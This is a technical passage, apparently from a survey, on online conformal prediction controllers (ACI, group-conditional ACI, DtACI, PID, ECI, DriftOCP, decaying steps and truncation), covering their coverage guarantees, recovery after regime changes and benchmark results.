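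Some methods keep regret low over every stretch of time, but Gui and colleagues note that even this stricter standard doesn't directly imply coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) identifies a version of regret that does, called linearized regret. It replaces each round's loss with a straight line whose slope depends only on whether the round was a hit or a miss. The slopes add up to the excess of misses (with the sign reversed), so if the excess grew large, some fixed threshold far from the controller's would beat it by a wide margin, and linearized regret would be high.

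Swap regret is another measure that detects the failure in the example. For each threshold the controller used, it measures how much lower the loss would have been if the controller had used one other value in every round with that threshold. In the example, the score was 0.5 every time the threshold was 0.4, so replacing 0.4 with 0.5 would have removed the loss entirely. The controller therefore has high swap regret even though it has no ordinary regret.

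This question closely resembles threshold calibration, which is also checked separately on each set of rounds that share a threshold. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret implies threshold-calibrated coverage, and that accurate enough calibration implies low swap regret. If the controller has low swap regret within each group, its coverage is multivalid, so existing swap-regret algorithms can be used instead of MVP. The proof assumes that the scores in each set of rounds are well spread out, without clusters or large gaps, which is a stronger assumption than MVP's smoothness condition.

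### Extending ACI to groups

Ramalingam and colleagues also extend ACI with an algorithm much simpler than MVP. Group-conditional ACI keeps one parameter for each group, and its threshold for a case is the sum of the parameters for the groups that contain that case. After a miss, the algorithm raises each of those parameters by η(1 − α), and after a hit, it lowers each by ηα.

In the price example, suppose one group contains all hours and another only the quiet ones, with parameters starting at 0.400 and 0. Each missed quiet hour raises both parameters by 0.045. The busy hours in between lower only the first, so the second keeps growing. After six missed quiet hours, the second has reached 0.270. The threshold in the seventh quiet hour is 0.355 + 0.270 = 0.625, enough to cover an error of $60.

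If the parameters start at zero, each one equals η times the group's excess of misses, so the guarantee depends on how large a parameter can get. With a single group, the threshold can't leave its band, and that settles the matter. With several groups, only the sum controls hits and misses, and individual parameters might drift far apart in opposite directions. The best that Ramalingam and colleagues can prove is that the excess in any group, for k groups, is at most

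√(T(k(1 − α)² + 2(1 − α)/η))

For the AMD data with 20 groups and η = 1, this comes to about 308 misses, or 5.8 percentage points over all 5,283 days. Group 20 has only 264 days, so the bound is useless for that group.

In Ramalingam and colleagues' experiments, the parameters stayed small. They conjecture that a much better bound holds when each case is either fully in a group or fully outside it, and they show that it can't hold when cases may partly belong to a group. Bharti and colleagues list a later variant whose excess doesn't grow with T, but whose bound doubles with every added group. With 25 groups, the variant's bound becomes tighter than the original method's only after about 45 trillion rounds.

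Ramalingam and colleagues compared their algorithm, group-conditional ACI, with MVP on the noisy AMD data, on measurements of aircraft wing sections with an artificial shift, and on census incomes that switch from California to Pennsylvania partway through. Their algorithm approached the target much faster on all three, while MVP failed to converge fully in some of the smaller groups. But they compared coverage, not the width of the sets, and used a step size of η = 1, which can make the sets swing between very large and very small. An algorithm that swings like that also reaches its target quickly. Group-conditional ACI doesn't promise threshold calibration, so its guarantee doesn't rule out these swings, and such a large step also makes its regret guarantee useless.

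### Choosing the groups

All these methods protect only the groups that the user names in advance, and it must be possible to tell whether a case belongs to a group before the controller sets the threshold. "Hours with few traders" can work as a group if the number of traders is available in time, but "hours in which the price crashes" can't. An attacker who can choose the timing will also look for cases outside the named groups.

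Groups also need enough rounds. With 20 groups, η = 1 and a million rounds, the bound for group-conditional ACI guarantees a gap of at most five points only for groups with at least about 85,000 rounds. This bound shrinks only if a group's size grows faster than √T. The bound for Bharti and colleagues' own algorithm, which needs no step size, shrinks for much rarer groups, as long as their size grows faster than log T.

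Even then, coverage within a group is an average over time. Bharti and colleagues simulated 50,000 rounds with 50 groups and, a third of the way through, sharply raised the scores of one group that appeared in only 5% of rounds. Group-conditional ACI with a step of 0.01 still had adequate coverage in every group over the whole simulation, but it responded poorly to the change, with long streaks of misses.

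Small groups can also end up with no guarantee at all. The census data have nine codes for race, and Bastani and colleagues left four of them out of their test because so few people had those codes. MVP's guarantee did not extend to those four groups.

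## How fast controllers recover after a regime change

A controller can meet its long-run target and still be badly wrong for weeks after the data change. How long it stays wrong depends on how far the threshold must move and how far it moves each round. In the basic controller, a miss raises the threshold by η(1 − α) and a hit lowers it by ηα.

Suppose a large exchange fails and the forecast errors in the price example jump from about $40 to about $90. The threshold then has to rise from 0.4 to 0.9, and every round is a miss until it reaches 0.9. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each miss adds 0.045, so the rise takes 12 rounds. If the errors later return to $40, every round is a hit until the threshold is back at 0.4. Each hit subtracts only 0.005, so the return takes about 100 rounds.

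| Required threshold | η = 0.05 | η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.5 | 12 rounds | 112 rounds |
| Falls by 0.5 | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |

With hourly rounds, the controller with the small step takes almost five days to adjust to the crisis and about six weeks to come back down afterwards.

The target causes this asymmetry, since one miss has to offset nine hits at α = 0.1. A stricter target makes the difference larger. At α = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the climb takes 11 rounds and the descent takes 1,000. Safety depends on the climb, which is fast, but during the descent the intervals are far too wide, so the lending service offers much smaller loans than it could.

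Short crises can recur just as the threshold finishes its slow descent. Suppose each crisis lasts 12 hours and is followed by 108 calm hours. With η = 0.05, the 12 misses raise the threshold by 0.54, and it reaches the necessary level just as the crisis ends. The 108 hits then lower it by 0.54 just before the next crisis begins. The miss rate is exactly 10% overall but 100% during every crisis.

Real errors vary in size, so the threshold usually slows down as it approaches the correct value. In the earlier example where every error doubled, the miss rate jumped from 10% to 55% and the correct threshold rose from 0.36 to 0.72. On average, each round moves the threshold by η times the difference between the current miss probability and α. With evenly spread scores and η = 0.05, each round closes 6.25% of the remaining gap, and the miss rate falls to 15% after about 34 rounds. With η = 0.005,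 that takes about 350 rounds. Gibbs and Candès derive the same geometric decay for the version of ACI that adjusts a level.

The number of extra misses equals the distance divided by η, however gradual the climb. Here, that is 7.2 misses for the large step and 72 for the small one.

### What a larger step costs

A large step keeps moving the threshold after it has reached the right place, because every hit or miss is partly luck. In the example of doubled errors, if rounds are independent, the chance of a miss after the threshold has settled typically differs from 10% by about five percentage points with η = 0.05, and by less than two with η = 0.005. A step ten times larger cuts the delay to a tenth but makes these swings about three times larger (the square root of ten).

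Gibbs and Candès put both effects into one formula. They assume that a hidden state of the world switches at random and determines how the data are generated, that the model and its calibration scores stay fixed, and that the controller has been running for a long time. The average squared gap between the chance of a miss and the target is then at most

L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2

Here γ is the step on the level scale, D is the average distance that the ideal level moves per round, and L measures how strongly the miss rate responds to the level. The first term accounts for lagging behind the ideal level, and the second for swinging around it. The best step is √(2D), so it is larger when the data change faster. With D = 0.0001 and L = 1, the best step is about 0.014, and even then the bound allows a typical gap of 12 percentage points.

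Users don't know D in advance, and Gibbs and Candès say the formula can't be applied directly in practice. They chose a step size of 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting it adapt to the shifts they saw.

### The original tests of ACI

The 2021 tests used that step for two problems. In the stock-market test, a standard volatility model, refitted daily, forecast each day's squared return. Gibbs and Candès chose four of 12 stocks for the main results because the fixed-level comparison method clearly failed on those four, though they report that ACI performed well on all 12.

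The 500-day windows can hide a slow recovery. Ten misses in a row raise a window's miss rate by only about two percentage points, which is within normal random variation when each day has a 10% chance of a miss.

The choice of score strongly affected how stable ACI's coverage was. Gibbs and Candès divided each forecast error by the predicted volatility, which keeps the scores at a similar size in calm and turbulent markets. When they used the raw error instead, coverage swung much more widely around 90%, though a larger step partly fixed this. Much of the robustness in the main test therefore came from the score, which removed most of the regime change before it reached the controller.

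The second test was based on the 2020 US presidential election. *The Washington Post* used a conformal method on election night to predict vote totals by county. Gibbs and Candès rebuilt the main elements of that method and predicted Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties from data on ethnicity, age, sex, income and education. They ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west, and at random within each zone, so the data changed abruptly a few times during the simulated night. With a fixed level, coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, but ACI kept coverage over windows of 300 counties near 90% throughout.

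These results show that the feedback loop helps with real shifts, but they come from two domains and one step size. Gibbs and Candès described how to choose the step size automatically as an open problem.

### Controllers that adjust their own step

One solution is to run several copies of ACI at once, each with a different step size. Zaffran and colleagues did this in 2022 with AgACI, and Gibbs and Candès followed with dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI). Each copy updates its own level from its own hits and misses. The controller combines the copies and gives more weight to those whose thresholds have been close to recent scores, so it needs the scores themselves as well as the hits and misses.

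In a calm period the copies with small steps have the best record, and after a jump the copies with large steps overtake them. The combination can't move faster than its fastest copy, and it loses some time while the weights shift. It also needs its own proof of coverage, because adding up the updates shows only that each copy's miss rate approaches the target, and the combined threshold misses in different rounds. *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists DtACI among the methods with a long-run guarantee for any data.

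Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) use strongly adaptive online learning, which aims for low regret over every interval of time. Their method keeps starting new copies of an updating rule, runs each for a limited period, and weights them by performance. A copy started after a regime change isn't slowed by a long record from the old regime. Regret over the 100 rounds after a jump is measured against the best fixed threshold for those rounds, so good results from before the jump can't make up for a slow recovery. However, low regret, even over every interval, doesn't directly imply correct coverage.

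The PID controller takes its name from the proportional, integral and derivative terms of control engineering. The proportional term is the basic update. The integral term reacts to the accumulated excess of misses and provides the long-run guarantee. A second forecasting model, the scorecaster, replaces the derivative term. It predicts the next score from past scores and any other useful data. If errors rise every Monday, the scorecaster can raise the threshold before the first Monday miss, which no purely reactive update can do. But a poor scorecaster adds its own errors to the threshold.

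Podkopaev and colleagues (2024) remove the step size by using betting theory. The controller starts with an imaginary wealth and uses the threshold as its stake, which wins money after a miss and loses it after a hit. In the standard version of the betting rule, the stake in round t is the current wealth multiplied by the sum of past values of e − α, divided by t. With a starting wealth of 1, α = 0.1 and only misses, the first four thresholds are 0, 0.45, 0.84 and 1.46. The threshold accelerates because each win increases the wealth available to stake.

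Wu and colleagues also list this method among those with a long-run guarantee. It will probably recover more slowly from a jump that comes late, after a long calm period, because it divides by t and each new miss therefore changes the stake less as the record grows.

### Using the size of the error

All updates based only on hits and misses treat a near miss and a huge miss alike. The error-quantified update of Wu and colleagues, ECI, adds a term for the distance between the score and the threshold:

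q_{t+1} = q_t + η[e_t − α + (s_t − q_t) · f′(s_t − q_t)]

The function f is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and f′ is its slope. The extra term is positive after a miss and negative after a hit, so it always moves the threshold in the same direction as the basic update. Its size grows with the error up to a point but shrinks for very large errors, so that a single outlier doesn't move the threshold too far.

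For scores between 0 and 1 and the curve that Wu and colleagues use, the term mainly speeds up the threshold's descent. A miss by 0.5 moves the threshold 13% further than the basic update would, which shortens the climb in the table from 12 rounds to 11. A hit by 0.5 moves it more than twice as far as the basic update would, which shortens the descent from 100 rounds to about 65. But the effect depends on the units of the score. The term is largest when the score is about 1.5 units from the threshold and practically zero at ten units, so if errors were measured in dollars, ECI would adjust to a score $10 from the threshold practically as the basic update does.

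ECI has two guarantees, and neither is much use in practice. The first is that, with a 10% target, ECI misses at most once in any ten consecutive rounds, but this holds only if the step is more than 20 times the range of the scores. With a step that large, one miss raises the threshold so far that the set contains everything for most of the next nine rounds, much like the rule that alternates between full and empty sets.

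The second guarantee allows any step size, but its bound includes a term that is proportional to the steepest slope of f and doesn't shrink with time. For the curve in the experiments, this term is at least 25 percentage points when scores lie between 0 and 1. A flatter curve would make it smaller but would also weaken the extra feedback. The basic update has no such term, so ECI's faster reaction comes with a weaker long-run guarantee.

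Wu and colleagues tested the controllers with three forecasting models (Prophet, AR and Theta) on stock prices, electricity demand, temperatures in Delhi and a simulated series. The simulated series has 2,000 rounds, and the relation between inputs and outcome changes abruptly at rounds 501 and 1,501. The table gives the average interval width for some of these tests. SF-OGD, an updating rule from Bhatnagar and colleagues' work, scales its step by the size of past updates. Wu and colleagues didn't report results for the full strongly adaptive method.

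| Method | Simulated changes, Prophet | Google stock, AR | Electricity, Prophet | Electricity, Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic threshold update | 8.49 | 33.76 | 0.433 | 0.081 |
| SF-OGD | 12.48 | 28.31 | 0.419 | 0.106 |
| PID | 11.02 | 64.88 | 0.207 | 0.413 |
| ECI | 8.16 | 19.95 | 0.384 | 0.071 |

ECI's advantage is large for Google but only 4% on the simulated series, the only one with known abrupt changes. For electricity, PID's intervals are by far the narrowest with Prophet and by far the widest with Theta. Wu and colleagues explain that PID's scorecaster can make up for a weak forecasting model but widens the intervals when the model is already good. The scorecaster also received electricity data from a neighbouring state, which the other methods didn't use.

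ACI's average width is infinite in all of these tests because its cut-off comes from past scores and it sometimes has to output the set of all outcomes.

In these tests, Wu and colleagues tried a range of step sizes for each baseline and reported the best result. This gave the baselines an advantage they wouldn't have in real use, where a user has to choose a step size before the data arrive.

### Why overall coverage cannot rank the methods

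In all of those tests, every method's overall coverage lies between 89.2% and 91.0%. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) explain why such figures can't be used to tell which method handles a change best. They study controllers that give past scores different weights when computing the cut-off, for example by giving recent scores more weight. The ACI bound is the same for every choice of weights, so even a controller with useless weights must come close to the target.

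Over a shorter window of K rounds, the miss rate exceeds the target by exactly the drop in the level divided by Kγ. With γ = 0.02 and a 10% target, a miss rate of 20% over 120 rounds corresponds to a drop of 0.24. The long-run guarantee permits such a drop as long as the level recovers later.

Opoku and Banahene therefore report three other figures: the miss rate in the first 150 rounds after each known change, the highest miss rate in any 120 consecutive rounds, and the average threshold. The average threshold shows how cautious a controller was, which matters because a controller can always reduce its misses by being more cautious. The table shows the averages over five simulated streams with 30 runs each and a target miss rate of 10%.

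| Method | Overall coverage | Misses after a change | Misses in worst window | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 33.4% | 80.2% | 98.6% | 0.450 |
| Recent scores, fixed level | 85.4% | 31.1% | 52.4% | 0.758 |
| ACI, short window of scores | 90.1% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.764 |
| PromptShift-CRC | 90.1% | 9.0% | 18.6% | 0.760 |
| DtACI | 90.9% | 7.9% | 15.8% | 0.741 |
| Basic threshold update | 89.1% | 13.8% | 23.1% | 0.755 |

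These figures are necessary because, in the last row, the basic update is within a point of the target overall, but after a change it misses over 50% more often than ACI with a short window. This tests only PID's proportional term, not the integral term or the scorecaster.

DtACI had the fewest misses after a change and in the worst window, and its average threshold was lower than that of the other adaptive methods. It missed less partly because it covered slightly more than the target overall. When Opoku and Banahene compared it with ACI at equal average thresholds, its advantage after a change shrank to between 0.15 and 0.5 percentage points. The differences in the worst window are modest too. Even if every round had a 10% chance of a miss, a window of 120 rounds could easily have 17% or 18% misses by chance.

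### Drift-aware weights on language-model streams

Opoku and Banahene set out to test PromptShift-CRC, a method that controls the risk of a language model's answers when users' prompts change over time. It compares the current prompt with past ones and gives similar prompts more weight when setting the cut-off. If the current prompt is unlike anything in the recent past, it relies on the latest prompts instead. It then updates the level as ACI does.

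It was tested on outputs of three small open models. One stream consisted of 2,565 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and the risk was 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The typical risk varied greatly between groups of subjects, but its 90th percentile, which the threshold has to match, stayed between 0.955 and 0.980, so there was almost nothing to adapt to and all methods did equally well. The thresholds were so high that a rule allowing the model to answer only when the threshold is 0.5 or less would have blocked at least 99.9% of the answers.

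A more demanding test used a stream of 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. GPT-2 continued each prompt, and a classifier rated the continuation's toxicity. Opoku and Banahene sorted the prompts into four bands by the toxicity of the prompt itself and presented the bands in all 24 possible orders. The 90th percentile of the risk ranged from 0.004 in the mildest band to 0.583 in the harshest.

With a fixed threshold, the miss rate after a change was 14.4%. PromptShift-CRC reduced it to 9.5%, while ACI reduced it to 10.0% with a short window of past scores and 9.3% with a long one. When the two methods had equal average thresholds, PromptShift-CRC's miss rate was 0.1 percentage points lower than ACI's, with a standard error of 0.1 points. PromptShift-CRC missed 12.1% in the first 25 rounds after a change and 9.0% in the next 125, so averaging over all 150 rounds hides part of the delay.

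The similarity weights added little because they were nearly uniform. For a prompt from the harshest band, other prompts from that band got only 1.03 times as much weight as the rest. Sharpening the weights didn't consistently help either. Opoku and Banahene also arranged the prompts so that each band returned several times, which should favour a method that can reuse similar old cases. PromptShift-CRC still matched ACI almost exactly, while DtACI, which ignores the content of the prompts, did better by about 0.6 points.

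The distance between the current prompt and past prompts wasn't a reliable warning sign either. On the toxicity stream, the rounds with the largest distances had fewer misses than the others.

PromptShift-CRC does protect against a badly chosen window. Short windows worked best on the simulated streams and long ones on the toxicity stream, and PromptShift-CRC did better than the worst window in every setting. The authors fixed their settings for the real streams before computing the results and reported their method's failures in detail, which makes the negative finding credible. The finding still rests on small models and on artificial orderings of fixed sets of prompts.

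### Detecting the change and starting again

The methods described so far adjust the threshold continually. DriftOCP, an algorithm by Liang and colleagues, instead holds the threshold fixed until the data give a reason to change it. The algorithm works in blocks of rounds. The first block lasts 3 rounds, and each later block is three times as long as the one before.

1. Within a block, use the same threshold in every round.
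2. After each round, look back over every stretch that ends now and began within the block. For a stretch of n rounds, take the difference between the actual number of hits and the target number, and divide it by √n.
3. If any of these values exceeds an alarm limit σ, discard the block structure and start again with a block of three rounds. Keep the old threshold for those three rounds.
4. If the block ends without an alarm, set the threshold for the next block to the value that about 90% of the scores in this block stay below.

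Dividing by √n helps the algorithm distinguish a real change from chance. Over n independent rounds, chance typically moves the number of hits away from its expected value by an amount proportional to √n, while after a real change the difference grows in proportion to n. The algorithm checks all starting points because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the threshold covers too much for a while and then too little, the total since the start of the block may look correct even though recent coverage is too low.

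How quickly the alarm goes off depends on its limit. With σ = 4, as in Liang and colleagues' simulations, and a 10% target miss rate, the alarm goes off after 20 rounds if every round after a change is a miss, and after about 80 if the miss rate jumps to 55%. A threshold that is far too high is much harder to detect, because even an unbroken run of hits triggers the alarm only after 1,600 rounds. The block will often end before then.

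The basic controller with η = 0.05 finishes its climb in 12 rounds, before this alarm would go off. DriftOCP's advantage is in stable periods, when its blocks grow longer, so its threshold is based on more scores and doesn't swing with every hit and miss.

Liang and colleagues judge the method by cumulative regret, the sum over all T rounds of the gap between the target and the true chance of coverage given past data. They prove that the regret for N abrupt changes is at most of order √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors.

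Adding up the threshold errors explains this rate. A threshold based on n independent scores has an error of order 1/√n, so the errors over a stable period of n rounds add up to about √n. With N + 1 equal periods of T/(N + 1) rounds, the total is about √((N + 1)T). Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds with two changes give a total of 173, or an average gap of 1.7 percentage points. With 99 changes, the average gap is ten points.

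For gradual change, the bound is of order √T + V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where V is the total drift. To get V, the largest change in the probability that a score falls below any given value is computed between each pair of consecutive rounds, and these changes are added up. The second term reflects a tradeoff, because a longer window of past scores reduces the effect of chance but includes more outdated data. With V = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds, again ignoring constants, the sum is about 564, an average gap of 5.6 points.

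Liang and colleagues also prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors. DriftOCP is therefore essentially optimal in their setting, and it requires no advance knowledge of the number or size of the changes.

However, the theorem uses a far higher alarm limit than the simulations. The sixth block starts at round 364 and lasts 729 rounds. With the theorem's limit, an alarm in that block would require more than 5,000 consecutive misses, so it could not go off even if every round were a miss. The proof describes how the regret grows over very long periods, while the evidence for quick detection comes from simulations with σ = 4.

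Those simulations ran for 10,000 rounds. In one of them, the noise in the outcomes quadrupled at round 4,000 and rose by another 75% at round 7,000. In the other three, the bias grew steadily, the noise grew steadily, or nothing changed. ACI with a large step adapted quickly but accumulated regret when nothing changed. With a small or shrinking step, it lagged behind the abrupt changes. The best step differed between the four cases, and DriftOCP did about as well as ACI with the best step for each. The comparison didn't include DtACI or any other method that tunes its own step, and those methods are more serious competitors to DriftOCP.

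All of these theorems assume independent rounds. Market data often violate this assumption, because volatile days come in clusters. Misses then cluster too, and the alarm can go off even though the market's underlying behaviour hasn't changed. The main version of DriftOCP also requires a model trained on separate data. A second version retrains the model as it runs, but its proof assumes that the learning method is stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes any prediction only slightly.

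DriftOCP has no long-run guarantee that holds for every data sequence. In the test of MVP with steadily rising scores, each score is larger than all earlier ones. DriftOCP takes its thresholds from past scores, so if it never goes above the largest score it has seen, it misses in every round of this sequence. Alarms don't help, because the threshold it sets after an alarm also comes from past scores. The basic controller avoids this problem because its threshold keeps rising until it produces a hit.

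This failure doesn't contradict the regret bound. With a little independent noise added, the rising scores satisfy the independence assumption, but their distribution changes completely every round. V is then about as large as T, so the bound allows a large gap in every round. DriftOCP is suited to data that change occasionally or slowly, and an opponent has no reason to keep to that pattern.

### Updating the forecasting model as well

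A threshold can only make up for a poor forecast by widening the interval. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler, 2026) examines how much it helps to update the model too. It uses two kinds of linear model, one that gives all past data equal weight and one that gradually forgets old data, with an effective memory of about 111 observations. The benchmark is a method that needs much more computation because it refits the forgetting model for every candidate outcome.

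In a simulated stream with two abrupt changes, the benchmark's intervals were 4.15 wide. With the model that never forgets, a threshold based mainly on recent errors produced intervals that covered 89.1% of outcomes but were 7.13 wide. With the forgetting model, the same kind of threshold produced intervals that covered 90.3% and were 4.20 wide, so updating the model removed almost all of the extra width relative to the benchmark.

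Chrétien and colleagues also combined the forgetting model with the basic threshold update. This combination needs very little memory and computing time. On gradual drift, it did as well as methods that need more of both, with 89.2% coverage. On the stream with abrupt changes, its coverage was only 87.6%. That figure is an average over the whole test period, so coverage just after each change must have been lower.

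The hardest real stream was two years of daily bicycle rentals, with a strong trend in demand. Even the benchmark covered only 86.7%, and the basic update with the forgetting model covered 77.3%. The update's step size was 1% of the standard deviation of rentals in the training data, so raising the threshold by one standard deviation would take 111 misses in a row, and the test lasted fewer than 600 days. Chrétien and colleagues conclude that whether the model forgets matters more than how the controller computes the threshold. They didn't test a larger step or a self-tuning controller, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

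## What a tight guarantee costs when the data are stable

A controller that reacts to hits and misses also reacts to luck. Suppose the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 0.9 is exactly the right threshold for a 10% target. If the basic controller with η = 0.05 starts there, any move from that point is away from the right value. Three misses in a row, which happen about once in 18,000 attempts, raise the threshold from 0.900 to 1.035, so the next eight sets contain every possible outcome.

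Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that a fixed step produces both full sets and empty sets infinitely often, even on independent data with an unchanging model. The empty sets hardly matter here, because the shortest route from 0.9 down to 0 is 180 hits in a row, which has a probability of about 10^−85. The main drawbacks are the full sets and the smaller swings around 0.9.

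The long-run guarantee makes these swings unavoidable. If every round has exactly a 10% chance of a miss, the number of misses in T rounds typically differs from T/10 by √(α(1 − α)T), which is 0.3√T. That is 30 misses over 10,000 rounds and 150 over 250,000. The basic controller guarantees a difference of at most 21 however long it runs, so it can't stay at the right threshold. It has to produce sets that are too wide after more misses than expected, and sets that are too narrow after fewer.

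Someone who looks only at coverage could mistake this for a strength. On electricity and image data, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured coverage over windows of 1,000 rounds and found that the controller with a fixed step stayed closer to 90% than the best constant threshold chosen in hindsight. They attribute this to overcorrection. After a chance run of misses, the controller issues a set so wide that the next round is certain to be a hit, so the swings in set size keep coverage steady across windows.

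### Steps that shrink over time

If large steps cause the swings, the controller can start with large steps and shrink them. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a step size of η_t = t^(−0.6) in their main experiments, so the step is 1 in the first round, 0.063 in round 100 and 0.004 in round 10,000.

With independent data and a fixed score function, the threshold converges to the right value, as long as only one value is right. The proof requires the step sizes to sum to infinity, so that the threshold can reach that value from any starting point, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the effect of chance dies out. Steps of the form t^(−a) satisfy both conditions when a is above 1/2 and at most 1. The threshold also converges while the forecasting model is still learning, provided the distribution of the model's scores converges. If that distribution is continuous, the chance of a miss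 in each individual round approaches α, which is a much stronger result than a long-run average miss rate of α.

The long-run guarantee survives in a weaker form. If the steps never increase, the excess of misses after T rounds is at most

(B + η_1)/η_T

for any data sequence. Each update moves the threshold by η_t(e_t − α), so e_t − α is that movement divided by η_t. The factor 1/η_t grows over time, and the proof splits it into its round-by-round increases. The increase in round r multiplies all the movement from round r onwards, which adds up to q_{T+1} − q_r and can't exceed the width of the band, B + η_1. The increases themselves add up to 1/η_T, which gives the bound.

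With B = 1 and steps of t^(−0.6), the bound on excess misses after T rounds is 2T^0.6. After 10,000 rounds, this is 502 misses, or 5 percentage points, compared with 21 misses for a fixed step of 0.05.

The more serious drawback is slow recovery from a late regime change. Suppose the errors in the price example jump after 10,000 hours, about 14 months, so that the threshold has to rise from 0.4 to 0.9. By then each miss raises the threshold by about 0.0036, so the climb takes about 140 hours, with a miss every hour, compared with 12 hours for the fixed step of 0.05. If the same jump came after 100 hours, the shrinking steps would need about nine hours, so the delay depends on how long the controller has been running.

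The user can reset the step to a larger value when the data seem to have changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound for arbitrary step sizes, which still shrinks to zero if resets are rare enough and the steps don't get too small. In their experiments, they reset the step after 10 misses or 30 hits in a row. With a 10% chance of a miss, a run of 30 hits happens by luck about once every 226 rounds, so this version keeps resetting the step even on stable data and loses much of the convergence that the shrinking steps were meant to provide.

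On about 3,000 series from M4, a large collection of forecasting data, fixed steps gave infinitely wide sets 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.7% for shrinking steps and 0.5% for shrinking steps with resets. Adding resets lowered coverage to 88.5%, while the other two methods stayed at about 90%. DtACI, which recovered best from abrupt changes in Opoku and Banahene's simulations, gave infinitely wide sets 3.7% of the time.

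### The point at which the guarantee starts to cost something

Shrinking steps show that a looser guarantee allows steadier sets, and Gui and colleagues work out how loose it has to be. They require the average miss rate to stay within κT^(−β) of the target after every number of rounds T, on every data sequence. So the number of misses can never exceed the target number by more than κT^(1−β), where β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1 this limit is a constant, as with the basic controller, and at β = 0 it grows in proportion to T, which is no real constraint once κ is large enough. Steps of t^(−0.6) with B = 1 correspond to β = 0.4 and κ = 2.

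They compare each controller with an ideal predictor that knows the distribution of the data and misses with probability exactly α in every round, given the past. They measure the controller's departure from this ideal by the disagreement, the expected number of rounds in which the outcome falls inside one of the two sets but outside the other. When both sets come from thresholds on the same score, the chance of disagreement in a round equals the gap between the two miss probabilities. Total disagreement then equals the cumulative regret of Liang and colleagues.

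The main theorem is that the smallest disagreement a controller can guarantee for independent data, under this constraint, is of order

T^max(1/2, β)

As in Liang and colleagues' setting, learning the distribution causes a loss of order √T, with or without a constraint. The constraint doesn't worsen that rate as long as β is at most 1/2. Above 1/2, the loss from the constraint dominates, and even a controller that knew the distribution from the start would incur it.

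The change comes at β = 1/2 because chance alone moves the number of misses in T rounds by about √(α(1 − α)T). If β is below 1/2, the permitted excess grows faster than this, so the ideal predictor rarely reaches the limit. If β is above 1/2, chance repeatedly pushes the ideal predictor past the limit, and the controller has to deviate from that predictor each time. The table shows this for α = 0.1, κ = 0.5 and 250,000 rounds.

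| β | Permitted excess | Typical excess of the ideal predictor | Lowest possible growth of disagreement | Growth for ACI with shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,003 | 150 | T^0.5 | T^0.65 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 150 | T^0.5 | T^0.75 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 150 | T^0.7 | T^0.85 |

A rough count explains the rate when β is above 1/2. Let W = κT^(1−β) be the limit. The ideal predictor's excess moves by chance by about W every W²/(α(1 − α)) rounds, and each time the controller has to change about W outcomes to stay within the limit. Over T rounds that makes about α(1 − α)T/W changes, which is proportional to T^β.

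### Stepping in only at the limit

Gui and colleagues also give a method that achieves the best rate. It runs split conformal prediction on all past scores and overrides it only when the constraint is about to be violated. In each round t, the controller does the following:

1. Take the excess of misses so far, counted from the sets it actually issued, and the current limit κt^(1−β).
2. If one more miss would push the excess above the limit, issue the full set.
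3. If one more hit would push it below minus the limit, issue the empty set.
4. Otherwise issue the split conformal set.
5. Record the hit or miss, and add the new score to the calibration data even if the controller has overridden the set.

Steps 2 and 3 can't both apply as long as κ is at least 1/2.

With β = 0.7 and κ = 0.5, the limit on excess misses after 995 rounds is about 3.97. If the excess is 3.5, a miss would raise it to 4.4, so the controller issues a full set. This guarantees a hit, which lowers the excess to 3.4, but a miss in the next round would still push it over the limit. After five full sets the excess is 3.0, and the controller returns to ordinary sets.

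ACI with shrinking steps can satisfy the same constraint, but its disagreement grows like T^((1+β)/2), which is faster than under truncation for every β strictly between 0 and 1. ACI's threshold moves after every observation and keeps fluctuating around the right value by an amount proportional to √η_t. Truncation changes the split conformal threshold only when the constraint requires it.

Gui and colleagues checked the rates in 500 simulated runs of 250,000 independent rounds each, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every run of the truncated method stayed within the limit throughout. Truncation added almost no disagreement at β = 0.3, and at 0.5 and 0.7 the added disagreement grew roughly as the theorem predicts. ACI's disagreement grew faster at all three values, even though it started at the right threshold.

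The difference is large in absolute terms too. In a rough calculation for this model with β = 0.7 and κ = 2, the chance of a miss differs from the target by an average of about 3 percentage points under ACI and less than 0.2 points under the truncated method. The model is deliberately simple, though, and nothing in it changes over time.

### What disagreement leaves out

A full set always covers the outcome, so it disagrees with the ideal predictor only when the ideal predictor misses, which happens one time in ten. When error is measured by disagreement, a full set therefore counts as a tenth of an error on average, even though the user learns nothing from it.

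Full and empty sets aren't especially rare under a tight constraint. With β = 0.7, κ = 0.5 and 250,000 independent rounds, a rough calculation gives about 3,900 full sets and 430 empty ones, or 1.7% of all rounds. Disagreement measures only the rounds whose result these sets change, which number about 770.

After a regime change, the proportion of full sets can be much higher. Suppose every error doubles at round 10,000, so that the split conformal sets miss 55% of outcomes instead of 10%. With β = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, the limit is 50 excess misses, which the controller reaches after about 110 rounds if it starts with no excess. From then on, it must use full sets in about 82% of rounds and ordinary sets in the rest to hold the overall miss rate near 10%, which is close to the full-set/empty-set rule. Split conformal prediction adapts slowly because it gives all past scores equal weight. After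 1,000 rounds of the new regime, its own sets would still miss about 53% of outcomes.

A looser constraint doesn't solve this. At β = 0.3, the constraint has no downside on stable data, but the limit is about 315 misses, and if the data changed, the controller would run at a 55% miss rate for about 700 rounds before truncation took effect.

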